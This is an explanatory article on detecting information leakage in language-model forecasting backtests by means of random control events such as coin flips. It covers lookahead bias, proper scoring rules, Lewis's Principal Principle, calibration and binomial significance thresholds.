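# Testing for above-chance accuracy on random control events: scoring rules, statistical power and many models

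## Why forecasters are tested on random events

Researchers judge a forecaster by comparing the probabilities it gives for events with what happens. For questions about the future, this takes months or years, so researchers who study language models often run a backtest, in which they ask the model about past events as though the date were earlier and score its answers immediately. But the model may already have the answers, because its training text can include news from after the event, and a model with web access may find such news online. A good score may then reflect foresight, access to the answers, or both, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

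Nobody can honestly expect to predict a fair coin better than half the time, so a forecaster that does so over many flips has received information about the results, taken a faulty test, or been very lucky. A *control event* is an event whose outcome is drawn at random with known probabilities, and which the tester includes because nobody can honestly predict it better than chance. *Leakage* is information about an outcome that reaches the forecaster when the test assumes it won't. For example, if someone flips twenty coins behind a screen and a mirror on the wall shows the guesser some of them, the flips are control events and what the guesser sees in the mirror is leakage.

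A model can remember which way a stock moved on a particular day. In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up roughly 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the jump, and asked whether the price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across all the firms and dates tested, the combined probability of "up" and "down" stayed well above zero for years inside the training period and fell to almost nothing right after December 2023, where the model's training text ends. A backtest that showed this model the Kodak headline and asked for a forecast would count its memory of the jump as forecasting skill.

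A model can answer questions about past events correctly without forecasting, and memory is only one of several ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on logic alone. Someone who is asked in 2025 "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", and knows that the tester can already grade the answer, can deduce that it is no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024 were about events that had resolved early in this way. Web searches restricted by date can also reveal later information. A search for the peace group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Prize from October. A search for "jan 6", limited to the years before 2020, ranked pages on American politics high,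 probably because later events had influenced the search engine's rankings. Official training cutoffs are also approximate. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in November when the prompt said its cutoff was that month, though Paleka and colleagues allow that it could have guessed. When questions come from prediction markets, a model may copy the crowd's published probabilities.

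The standard defence is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and to suspect leakage if it does better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. It scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training text, and split the questions by date. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half, because even without leakage, a model's training text is more informative about the weeks after its cutoff than about a time a year later.

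They also proved that backtest data alone, however plentiful, cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. On questions from before the cutoff, the observed average score m equals the score m₀ that the model would have earned from legitimate knowledge, minus the improvement L from leakage: m = m₀ − L. The data determine m, but not m₀ or L. If m is 0.15, m₀ could be anything from 0.15 to 1 (the worst possible score), and L anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would not narrow these ranges, so estimating m₀ requires information from outside the backtest.

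Zhang and Stadie determine how a forecaster would score without leaked information by using a known cutoff date or a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. For a control event, this baseline follows from the event's design. Without inside information, the expected Brier score on a fair coin cannot fall below 0.25, because a forecast of 1/2 scores exactly (1/2)² = 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and any other forecast does worse on average. So if a forecaster's true average on coin flips is 0.20, leakage has lowered it by at least 0.05.

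### Telling a leak from luck

However, we never observe a true average. The result of twenty flips, or two hundred, depends partly on luck, and we need a few terms from statistics to account for that luck.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test. In this case, it is that the guesses carry no information about the flips, so each guess has a probability of 1/2 of being right. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the guesser in front of the screen gets 15 of the 20 right. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of twenty flips, 21,700 match any given list of guesses in at least 15 places, so the p-value is about 0.021. An honest guesser does this well about once in 48 attempts. The p-value is not the probability that the guesser is honest, which also depends on how likely a mirror was before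 the test.

The *false-alarm rate*, written α, is the probability that the tester reports leakage when there is none. The tester sets it in advance by choosing a rule. The rule "report leakage at 15 or more right" has a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, and lowering the threshold to 14 raises the rate to 5.8%. *Power* is the probability that the tester reports leakage when there is leakage of a stated size. If the guesser sees each coin in the mirror with probability 0.4, she is right on 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7 of the flips on average. She then gets at least 15 of 20 right with probability 0.42, which is the power of the first rule. If she sees only one coin in ten, the power drops below 6%, so a test with 20 flips will almost always miss a leak that small.

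### A definition, and two experiments

Economists call leakage from the future *lookahead bias*. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave it a formal definition. Let Y be the outcome. The researcher decides which information a forecast may use, normally everything available up to some date. The best forecast from that information is the conditional expectation μ, and the outcome is then

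Y = μ + ε,

where ε is the irreducible error, the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen from the permitted information. A forecast F that uses only permitted information has zero covariance with ε: it does not tend to run high when ε is high, or low when ε is low. Lookahead bias is the case where

Cov(F, ε) ≠ 0.

For a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, μ is 1/2 and ε is +1/2 or −1/2. A forecaster who answers 0.7 every time is wrong about the odds, but the forecast's covariance with ε is zero because the forecast never changes. A forecaster who sees a share λ of the flips in the mirror, and answers 1 or 0 on those and 1/2 on the rest, has a covariance of λ/4. The researcher knows μ exactly for the coin, but on an ordinary question she would have to estimate it before she could say anything about ε, and a clever forecast would look much like a leaked one.

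Sarkar and Vafa looked for real outcomes, rather than coin flips, that can be treated as entirely unpredictable (all ε). In their first experiment, they sampled 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies present results to investors, from September to November 2019. They gave Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, the first 2,000 characters of each opening speech, told it to consider only information up to the call, and asked for the company's risks in 2020. The model named COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, although the term did not exist at the time of the calls. Without the instruction to ignore later information, the share was 12.2%.

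They also looked for subtler signs of the leak by running the same exercise on calls from 2018. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the risk lists for 2019 and in 8.0% of those for 2020. The rise comes from the lists that also named COVID-19, which had already revealed the leak. Only 1.2% of the lists for 2020 mentioned a pandemic or an outbreak without naming COVID-19, a smaller share than in the lists for 2019.

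The second experiment, which is closer to a coin flip, covered 732 contested races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. The prompt contained the two leading candidates' Ballotpedia biographies and an instruction to use only information from before election day. Llama-2 70B then had to complete the name of the likelier winner. Even in races won by 0.5% to 2%, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Pooling the five elections may understate the effect, because the model's training text ended in September 2022, two months before the last election.

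Sarkar and Vafa call their tests one-sided. When such a test finds something, leakage follows, provided that the outcome really was unpredictable. When it finds nothing, very little follows. The model may have absorbed the outcome and not drawn on it for that prompt, or its answer may reflect the outcome in a way that the test does not count, as when a risk list dwells on remote work but never names the virus. (Statisticians also speak of a one-sided p-value, which counts only unusually good results. That is a separate idea.)

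These results date from 2024 and concern a model from 2023. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models can set their knowledge aside on request. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and questions that resolved after them. The remaining gap was larger for models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from 2023 or later.

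Zhang and Stadie's objection applies to a gap in accuracy between questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, but Li and colleagues partly answer it by comparing two models on the same questions. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after them, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before them, had 0.204. On later questions the two models were close, at 0.23 and 0.21. The gap on the 2024 questions is therefore hard to attribute to the questions themselves. The comparison does not distinguish memory of the outcomes from memory of the news that led up to them.

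Other remedies also have limits. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company names from 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified the company in 70% of cases. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training twelve models on texts that stop at successive years from 2013 to 2024, but at 1.3 billion parameters each, they are far too small to stand in for a leading model.

### Unpredictable by assumption or by construction

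A forecaster in November 2019 clearly could not have written "COVID-19". The election test depends on a more doubtful assumption, common among political scientists, that very close races are coin flips. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Caughey and Sekhon (2011) found that close House races between 1942 and 2008 were partly predictable beforehand. The magazine *Congressional Quarterly* picked the winner in 31 of the 44 races (70%) where it had favoured one party in October and the final margin was under half a point. By their counts, always picking the party that already held the seat would have been right in 59 of 85 races this close. Candidates with clearly more political experience than their opponents also won 70% of the time, and a candidate's biography shows that experience.

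Eggers, Folke and colleagues (2013), in *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects*, replied with data on 20 kinds of election in ten countries. They did not find the same advantage anywhere else and suggested that the House pattern might be due to chance. Sarkar and Vafa cite the published version of this study to support their assumption, but their races come from the House, where the pattern had appeared.

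For margins up to 2%, picking the party that already held the seat would have been right in only 181 of Caughey and Sekhon's 320 races (57%), so an accuracy of 70–80% probably reflects a good deal of leakage. But nobody knows exactly how far above 50% accuracy would be without leakage, so the size of the leak is equally uncertain.

Questions that resolve after a model's cutoff avoid leakage, but the baseline accuracy on them still depends on how predictable the subject is. *TEMPO* (2026), which presents a method for limiting models to what was known at a past date, reports accuracies of 0.476 and 0.497 for two models on 100 stock questions each, about what chance would give. One of these models reached 0.707 on 90 legal questions, also from after the cutoff, because precedent and procedure are legitimate guides to a ruling.

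When a random generator decides the outcome, the baseline can be calculated. In 2024 a user of the prediction market Manifold posted a question titled *Probability Calibration for Election Day 2024*. The answer depended on the last two digits of the number published at midnight GMT on November 6 by the Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers from the US standards institute NIST. Each digit is one of sixteen symbols, 0–9 or A–F, so there are 256 equally likely pairs. The option "00" had a probability of 1/256, a zero followed by anything else 15/256, a letter in first place 96/256, and all remaining pairs 144/256. The Beacon produced 7E, so the last option won. A forecaster could get these probabilities wrong, but studying past draws would not change them.

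### Draws before and after the forecast

The time of the draw matters as much as its randomness, because the result can leak once the draw has taken place. Manifold's *What team will win the Super Bowl LIX (2025) coin toss?* concerns an event described in the question as purely random. Nobody could know the result before the game, but the press reported it afterwards, and a model trained on later text may recall it. The answer to the Beacon question, 7E, is also now on a public web page.

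A random draw can reveal leakage only if it took place before the forecast and the tester believes the forecaster can't reach the result. The tester chooses which route to examine by choosing where the results are kept. Publicly reported tosses can test for leakage through memory and web search, while a list of flips in a private file can test whether the forecaster has access to the tester's own records.

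The outcome of a random draw that has not happened yet cannot leak to a forecaster if the generator is unpredictable. An ordinary computer program calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can work out the outcome before the draw. If the generator is sound and luck is an implausible explanation, above-chance accuracy on draws made after the forecast means that something is wrong with the test, for instance that somebody could still change the forecasts after the draw.

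At least one benchmark has discarded questions that could serve as random controls. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025 and kept 392. They removed questions such as "Daily coinflip" as noise because these give no real signal of forecasting competence. They are right, and this is also why such questions are useful for checking leakage. In the same study, they gave models news snippets with a date limit, found that later articles sometimes got through, and deleted those they caught. Coin flips with published results could have helped them look for any they missed, but a stranger's daily flip gets far less coverage than a decision on tariffs, so a clean result on coin flips may not carry over to tariff questions. A private flip also can't be verified by anyone else, unlike the Beacon's number,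 which anyone can look up.

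## What a forecaster should answer when the chances are known

A forecaster who knows the chance of an outcome, and knows nothing else that bears on it, should give that chance as the forecast. For heads on a fair coin this is 1/2, for a six on a fair die 1/6, and for "00" as the last two digits of the Beacon's number 1/256. Each of these is a *chance probability*, p₀, the probability that the random draw itself gives the outcome. The condition "knows nothing else that bears on it" matters here because a forecaster with leaked information about the outcome doesn't meet it.

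### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis gave the rule its best-known form in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He distinguished two kinds of probability. *Chance* is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as an atom's chance of decaying within a year. *Credence* is a person's degree of belief. He then asked four questions about a coin to be tossed at noon.

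Suppose you are sure that a coin is fair and know nothing else relevant. Your credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose you learn that the coin's weight is off centre and that 86 of its last 100 tosses came up heads, yet you remain sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Lewis says your credence should still be 50%, because past tosses bear on the next one only through what they reveal about its chance, and you are already sure of that chance (perhaps unreasonably, as he allows).

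Now it is afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. You are as sure as ever that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should be close to 100%. In the last question there is no witness and you are unsure about the coin. You give 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average:

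0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

Lewis called the general rule the *Principal Principle*, and it has five ingredients:

- C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the starting beliefs of someone who would hold reasonable beliefs whatever she went on to learn.
- A is a proposition about the outcome, such as "the coin falls heads".
- t is a time, for instance just before noon.
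- X is the proposition that the chance of A, at time t, is x.
- E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at t.

Then, with the vertical bar read as "given",

C(A | X and E) = x.

The principle would be empty if no evidence were admissible and inconsistent if all of it were. Lewis didn't define admissible evidence, but he described it as information that affects credence about an outcome only through credence about its chance. This generally includes all of history up to time t, such as earlier tosses and the exact shape of the coin. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on how the toss turned out. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates an exception to the rule about history with a crystal ball that reliably shows the future. Someone who sees heads in the ball should be nearly certain of heads, even if the coin is fair.

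Leakage is inadmissible evidence in this sense. A guesser who sees the coin in the mirror and a model whose training text reported the toss are both in the position of Lewis's afternoon listener, and neither is wrong to answer 0.99.

The choice of t matters because a result can leak only after the draw. On Lewis's view the past is no longer chancy, so once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0. The p₀ of a leak test is therefore the chance just before the draw, and the evidence has to be admissible at that moment. A forecaster who is asked in the afternoon, after the coin has landed, should still answer 1/2 if she has heard from no witness, because her evidence is the same as it was in the morning.

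### The same answer from the scores

Scoring rules lead to the same answer without any philosophy. Suppose an event has chance p₀, and a forecaster with no leaked information answers q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected score is

p₀(1 − q)² + (1 − p₀)q² = p₀(1 − p₀) + (q − p₀)².

The term p₀(1 − p₀) depends only on the event, so no answer can change it. The other term is the squared difference between the answer q and the chance p₀, which is zero only when q = p₀. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for medical predictions.

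A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Scoring the plain distance between forecast and outcome seems sensible but isn't proper. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, a forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 0.7 and only 0.30 for answering 1. If the tester squares the distance, exaggerating no longer lowers the expected penalty.

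The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better; with the sign reversed it is known as *log loss*. Its expected value is p₀ ln q + (1 − p₀) ln(1 − q). This falls short of the value at q = p₀ by

D(p₀‖q) = p₀ ln(p₀/q) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q)),

which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, so −D is at most p₀(q/p₀ − 1) + (1 − p₀)((1 − q)/(1 − p₀) − 1), and this sum is zero. Equality holds only at q = p₀, so the log score is strictly proper too.

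For a fair coin and a forecaster without a leak, the two rules give:

| Answer q | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 (ln 2) |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.916 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.308 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite |

Both rules penalise small errors only slightly, but they differ at the extremes. The log score gives an infinite loss when something forecast at zero probability happens. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. His mathematics department at York runs football prediction tournaments, and after it switched to log scores, some players went all-in towards the end and finished on minus infinity.

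The divergence also puts a price on a leak. Someone offers you even odds on a coin, and you know that it will land heads with probability 0.8. The best long-run policy, in MacKay's account of what gamblers call Kelly betting, is to stake 60% of your money on heads each time. The logarithm of your money then grows by D(0.8‖0.5) = 0.193 per toss on average, or about 21% compounded. (Swapping the arguments gives D(0.5‖0.8) = 0.223, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.)

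The best expected Brier score depends on p₀. It is 0.09 for an event with a one-in-ten chance and about 0.004 for the Beacon's "00". An average of 0.09 on one-in-ten events therefore shows no more skill than an average of 0.25 on coin flips. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores between groups with different underlying risks for the same reason. A tester who mixes coins, dice and lotteries has to calculate the baseline for each event separately.

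### Why defer to the chances?

These calculations weight the outcomes by their chances. A stubborn forecaster might ask why she should not weight them by her own opinions instead. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to answer her by deriving Lewis's principle from the value of accuracy. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle (2013)* sets out two versions. In the one from 2012, credences aim at the chances, much as full beliefs aim at the truth, so any distance from the chance is a defect in itself. The 2013 version keeps truth as the target and changes the rule of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lays it out roughly like this:

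1. A continuous, strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, measures how good a set of credences is.
2. If an alternative has a better expected score under every chance hypothesis that your evidence leaves open, and no other option beats that alternative in the same way, it is irrational to keep what you have.
3. It is a theorem that any credences which break the Principal Principle or the laws of probability have such an alternative, and that credences which obey both do not.
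4. So rationality requires you to obey both.

Suppose you know that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, and you answer 0.9. Moving to 0.8 cuts the avoidable part of your expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09 if the chance is 0.5, and from 0.01 to zero if it is 0.8. Since 0.8 is better in both cases, 0.9 is irrational. An answer of 0.6 can't be ruled out this way, because any change that helps under one hypothesis hurts under the other. Lewis's weighted average then gives a single answer in the range, weighting each possible chance by how much you believe it. When you know the chance, only one hypothesis remains, so p₀ is the only answer you can't improve.

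Fabrizio Cariani, in *Chance, credence and circles* (2017), objects that the second premise is too close to the conclusion. In his example, Steph is certain that Diana has a 0.4 chance of making a three-point shot, but is 90% confident that she will make it. If we weight by the chances, his answer of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.49, against 0.24 for an answer of 0.4. But in standard decision theory people weigh their options by their own credences. By Steph's credences, the expected score is 0.09 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.34 for an answer of 0.4, so he sees no reason to change his answer. We can fault him only if we let the chances overrule his credences wherever the two conflict, and Cariani finds it hard to see why anyone would accept that unless they wanted to vindicate principles like Lewis's.

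I think that objection succeeds, and Pettigrew concedes much of it. In a passage that Cariani quotes, he writes that his argument will not satisfy someone "not already convinced that we should defer to chances in some way". Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a guide to life*, starts instead from a rule about action: if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that gives the preferred outcome the higher chance. He derives a version of Lewis's principle from this rule and some weak conditions on choice. Steph could reject the rule too, but he would then have to defend buying the lottery ticket with the smaller chance of winning.

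The dispute matters little for a scored test. If Steph answers 0.9 on a thousand shots that each have a 0.4 chance of going in, his average Brier score will be near 0.49, whatever score he expected.

### Calibration and leakage

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the events to which it gives probability q, a share q happen. A forecaster can be calibrated on control events despite a large leak, even though people often treat calibration as a mark of honesty. In one variant of Lewis's afternoon question, a witness truthfully tells you that nine of ten tosses fell heads, without saying which. If you answer 0.9 for each toss, you are perfectly calibrated, and your Brier score is 0.09, far better than 0.25, the best expected score without the leak.

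A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which MacKay explains, separates the two properties. Sort the events into groups by the answer they received. Then

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share of events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between f and the share that happened within each group. Miscalibration (MacKay's term is "reliability") is the average squared gap between each group's answer and the share that happened in it. Without a leak, nobody can sort fair coin flips into groups with different chances, so the true resolution is zero. In a finite sample, luck will still produce a little measured resolution, which the tests described later address.

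Here are four forecasters on fair coins, where uncertainty is 0.25:

| Forecaster | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Picks a side at random and gives it 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Gets a tip that is right 90% of the time and gives it 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gets a tip that is right 60% of the time and gives it 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

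The forecaster who says 0.8 at random is badly miscalibrated but has no leak. The forecaster with the weak tip has a leak and backs the right side 60% of the time, but trusts the tip so much that the score is worse than chance. A tester who checked only whether the average score beat 0.25 would wrongly conclude that this forecaster had no leak.

Reporting p₀ also does not prove that a forecaster has no information about the outcomes. A guesser who sees every coin in the mirror but still answers 0.5 is calibrated and gives the standard answer, so no score can show that she saw the coins.

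On fair coins, though, good calibration can reveal a leak. Without a leak, half the coins that receive any given answer come up heads, so the only calibrated answer is 1/2. If a forecaster's answers of 0.9 come true 90% of the time over many flips, something has leaked, whereas in ordinary forecasting the same record would be a sign of skill. This inference requires events with equal chances. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to a mixture of events, half with a chance of 0.2 and half with a chance of 0.8, is calibrated and has no leak, but does not report p₀.

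### Cards and real coins

So far p₀ has been a number that everybody knows. In some apparently simple set-ups it moves during the test.

Experiments on extrasensory perception have long used a deck of 25 cards, with five cards for each of five symbols. A subject who guesses without feedback can expect five hits. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham's 1981 paper, *The Analysis of Sequential Experiments with Feedback to Subjects*, analyzes such experiments. If the experimenter shows each card after the guess, the subject can keep count and always name the symbol with the most cards left, which raises the expected number of hits to about 8.65. Over ten runs through the deck, she can expect about 86 hits instead of 50 without telepathy or a leak.

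After three red cards and one black are dealt from an ordinary pack of 52, the probability that the next card is red is 23/48, or about 0.48. A forecaster who has been shown those cards should answer 0.48, because 0.5 ignores what they reveal about the rest of the pack. Someone who keeps a perfect count and always guesses the colour with more cards left averages about 30 correct guesses in 52, compared with 26 without feedback.

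This case is awkward for the Principal Principle in its original form. The shuffle is the random draw, so the cards already shown are facts about how the draw turned out, and before the shuffle such facts are inadmissible. After the shuffle, the order is fixed and there is no chance left. A later version solves the problem by asking for the *conditional* chance, the chance of the outcome given the evidence E:

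C(A | E, and the chance of A given E is x) = x.

Philosophers adopted versions of this for a different reason, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*. On some theories, the chances depend on the whole history of the world, including its future. A fair coin then has a tiny chance of landing heads a million times in a row, but if it did, its chance of heads would never have been 1/2. This puzzle makes no practical difference to a test with coins, but the conditional form is still useful because it shows that p₀ should be the chance of the outcome given everything the forecaster is allowed to see. Leakage is then any other information that reaches the forecaster. For a fair draw, this p₀ is the same quantity as μ in Sarkar and Vafa's definition.

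A tester who wants a balanced list of twenty flips may fix it at ten heads and ten tails, which accidentally makes it work like a deck of cards dealt without replacement. If the forecaster knows this and sees each result before the next question, the last answer is certain, and always guessing the side with more flips left gets an average of 12.3 hits out of 20. Drawing each flip independently or withholding the results until the end avoids the problem.

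Physical coins have a smaller flaw. In 2023 František Bartoš and colleagues reported 350,757 flips by 48 people in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. The coins landed on their starting side about 50.8% of the time, as a physical model of the wobble in a tossed coin had predicted. The size of the effect varied from person to person. Heads and tails came up about equally often. A forecaster who knows which side started face up should therefore give that side a probability of about 0.508. If she doesn't know, or if the tester randomises the starting side, she should answer 0.5.

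Lewis had already doubted that anyone could be sure of exactly 50%, since he took "fair" to describe the whole arrangement of coin, tosser, air and landing surface. He suggested using radioactive decay instead. Knowing the starting side improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00006, so this effect could be mistaken for a leak only in an enormous test. Faulty devices can have much larger biases, which are discussed later as a cause of false alarms.

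### What language models state, and what they draw

A language model can state the probability that a fair coin lands heads, which is 0.5, or simulate a flip by writing "heads" or "tails". It produces text in small units called tokens, picking each one at random from probabilities that it computes, so a model that imitated a fair coin would give each word a probability of 0.5. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models are often much better at stating a probability than at producing outcomes with that probability.

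Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, five times with a plain request and five times with the word "fair" added. Both models answered "heads" all ten times, with an average token probability of at least 0.998. Both also answered "4" all ten times when asked to roll a die. In a few follow-up chats, the models explained the correct odds, but these were examples, not a measurement.

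In a larger experiment, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025, *Flipping Against All Odds*) asked four models for 100 separate draws at each coin bias from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. The share of 1s from Llama-3.1-70B was off by 0.25 on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a "1", and by 0.12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Longer reasoning before answering did not reliably help. But the same model was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated flips fitted a stated probability. The researchers therefore showed it flips from a real random generator and asked it to accept or reject each one, so that the accepted flips would have the desired bias. Its average error across the four prompt wordings fell from 0.20 to 0.06.

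*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs (2026)* describes the same gap between knowing and doing in Google's Gemini models and the Qwen3 family. Asked to pick evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", models seemed to prefer "up". Draws can look closer to the requested odds when a model makes many of them in a single reply. *Failure to Mix (2025)* reports a zigzag pattern in which models correct their earlier imbalance as they go, and *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players (2026)* argues that the apparent improvement comes from the model reading its own previous answers. This dependence would ruin a simulation, which needs independent draws, but it doesn't harm a leak test on fair coins, because an independent fair flip matches any guess half the time, however the model chose it.

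There is less evidence on stated probabilities, and it is less consistent. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on six types of distribution. For five of them, it named the type and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But for a coin described as having a 0.005 chance of heads, it gave the word "Heads" a probability of 0.678. About an hour of specialised training on one graphics processor reduced this to 0.041. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which a model told that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads repeats the figure accurately when asked, but its token probabilities do not match it.

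A result from Arabi and colleagues complicates the contrast. When they had the small model write out possible outcomes with a probability for each, its lists were as wrong as its draws. A model that names a distribution correctly can evidently still give the wrong probability for a particular outcome.

Wording also affects the answers that models state. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice? (2026)* compared recent models on textbook probability exercises and on problems designed to defeat intuition. The models did better on the textbook exercises, and incorrect suggestions in the prompt caused them to make errors. A control question should therefore state the odds plainly, omit any hint about the answer, and ask for the probability of a named outcome.

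If the tester instead asks the model to flip the coin and treats the token probability as a forecast, the result can be very misleading. A model that puts 0.999 on "heads" every time has an expected Brier score of 0.499 and an expected log loss of 3.45, which looks like severe overconfidence. The model has only failed to imitate a coin, and its constant answer is not evidence of a leak.

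## Counting correct guesses: the binomial test

A model that always answers "heads" imitates a coin badly, but its answers can still be tested for leakage. The simplest test, the *exact binomial test*, ignores stated probabilities. The forecaster names one outcome for each event, and the tester counts the correct guesses and calculates the probability of getting at least that many by luck alone. The test is named after the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with the same chance of success.

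For fair coin flips, the test has five steps:

1. The tester fixes the number of flips, n, and the false-alarm rate, α, in advance.
2. The forecaster names heads or tails for every flip. It has to pick a side, because the honest probability of 1/2 favours neither.
3. The tester counts the hits, k.
4. The tester adds up the probabilities of exactly k hits, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. This sum, the upper tail, is the p-value.
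5. If the p-value is α or less, the tester reports leakage.

As a formula,

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n guesses are right. Suppose a forecaster gets 26 of 40 flips right. Of the 1.1 trillion equally likely sequences of forty flips, about 44 billion match the guesses in at least 26 places, so the p-value is 0.040.

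Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, worked out which scores on hearing tests a patient could reach by guessing. They used the probability of exactly k hits rather than the probability of k or more, and treated a score as better than guessing if that probability was 5% or less. For 100 trials with two options, this makes 54 hits the highest score attributed to guessing, because exactly 55 has a probability of 4.8%. But the probability of 55 or more is 18%, so nearly one in five pure guessers would be judged better than guessing. With 1,000 trials, even the most likely score, exactly 500, has a probability of only 2.5%, so the rule would make every possible score significant.

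### Why the forecaster's habits don't matter

Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Whether the forecaster guesses "heads, heads, heads", "heads, tails, heads" or any other sequence, one outcome matches all three guesses, three match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none. The same counting works for any number of flips. The guesses can follow any pattern, because the test relies only on the coin's randomness.

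This is useful with language models, whose guesses can be strongly biased. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to simulate a fair toss, answered almost exclusively "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but leaned towards "Heads" in French. If a tester used these answers as guesses, the number of hits would be roughly the number of tails in the English test and the number of heads in the French one. Both counts have the same distribution, so the bias does not make a false alarm more likely in either language.

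Telling the forecaster each result before the next guess does no harm either, provided the flips are fair and independent, because the next flip is still even. (A balanced list with ten heads and ten tails fails this condition.)

The test's reliability depends on how the tester runs it. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, a forecaster who always says "heads" will look informed. A tester who interprets unclear replies after seeing the flip can inflate the score by reading them as correct. Forty answers about a single flip provide less evidence than answers about forty separate flips, because they are all scored against the same outcome. The same problem arises when many models answer the same questions.

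### Thresholds, and the gaps between them

The table gives the smallest number of hits that is significant for fair coin flips, counting only unusually high scores.

| Flips | Hits needed at 5% | As a hit rate | True false-alarm rate | Hits needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 2.1% | 16 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 4.0% | 28 |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 4.4% | 63 |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% | 3.8% | 117 |
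| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 4.7% | 538 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% | 4.9% | 5,117 |

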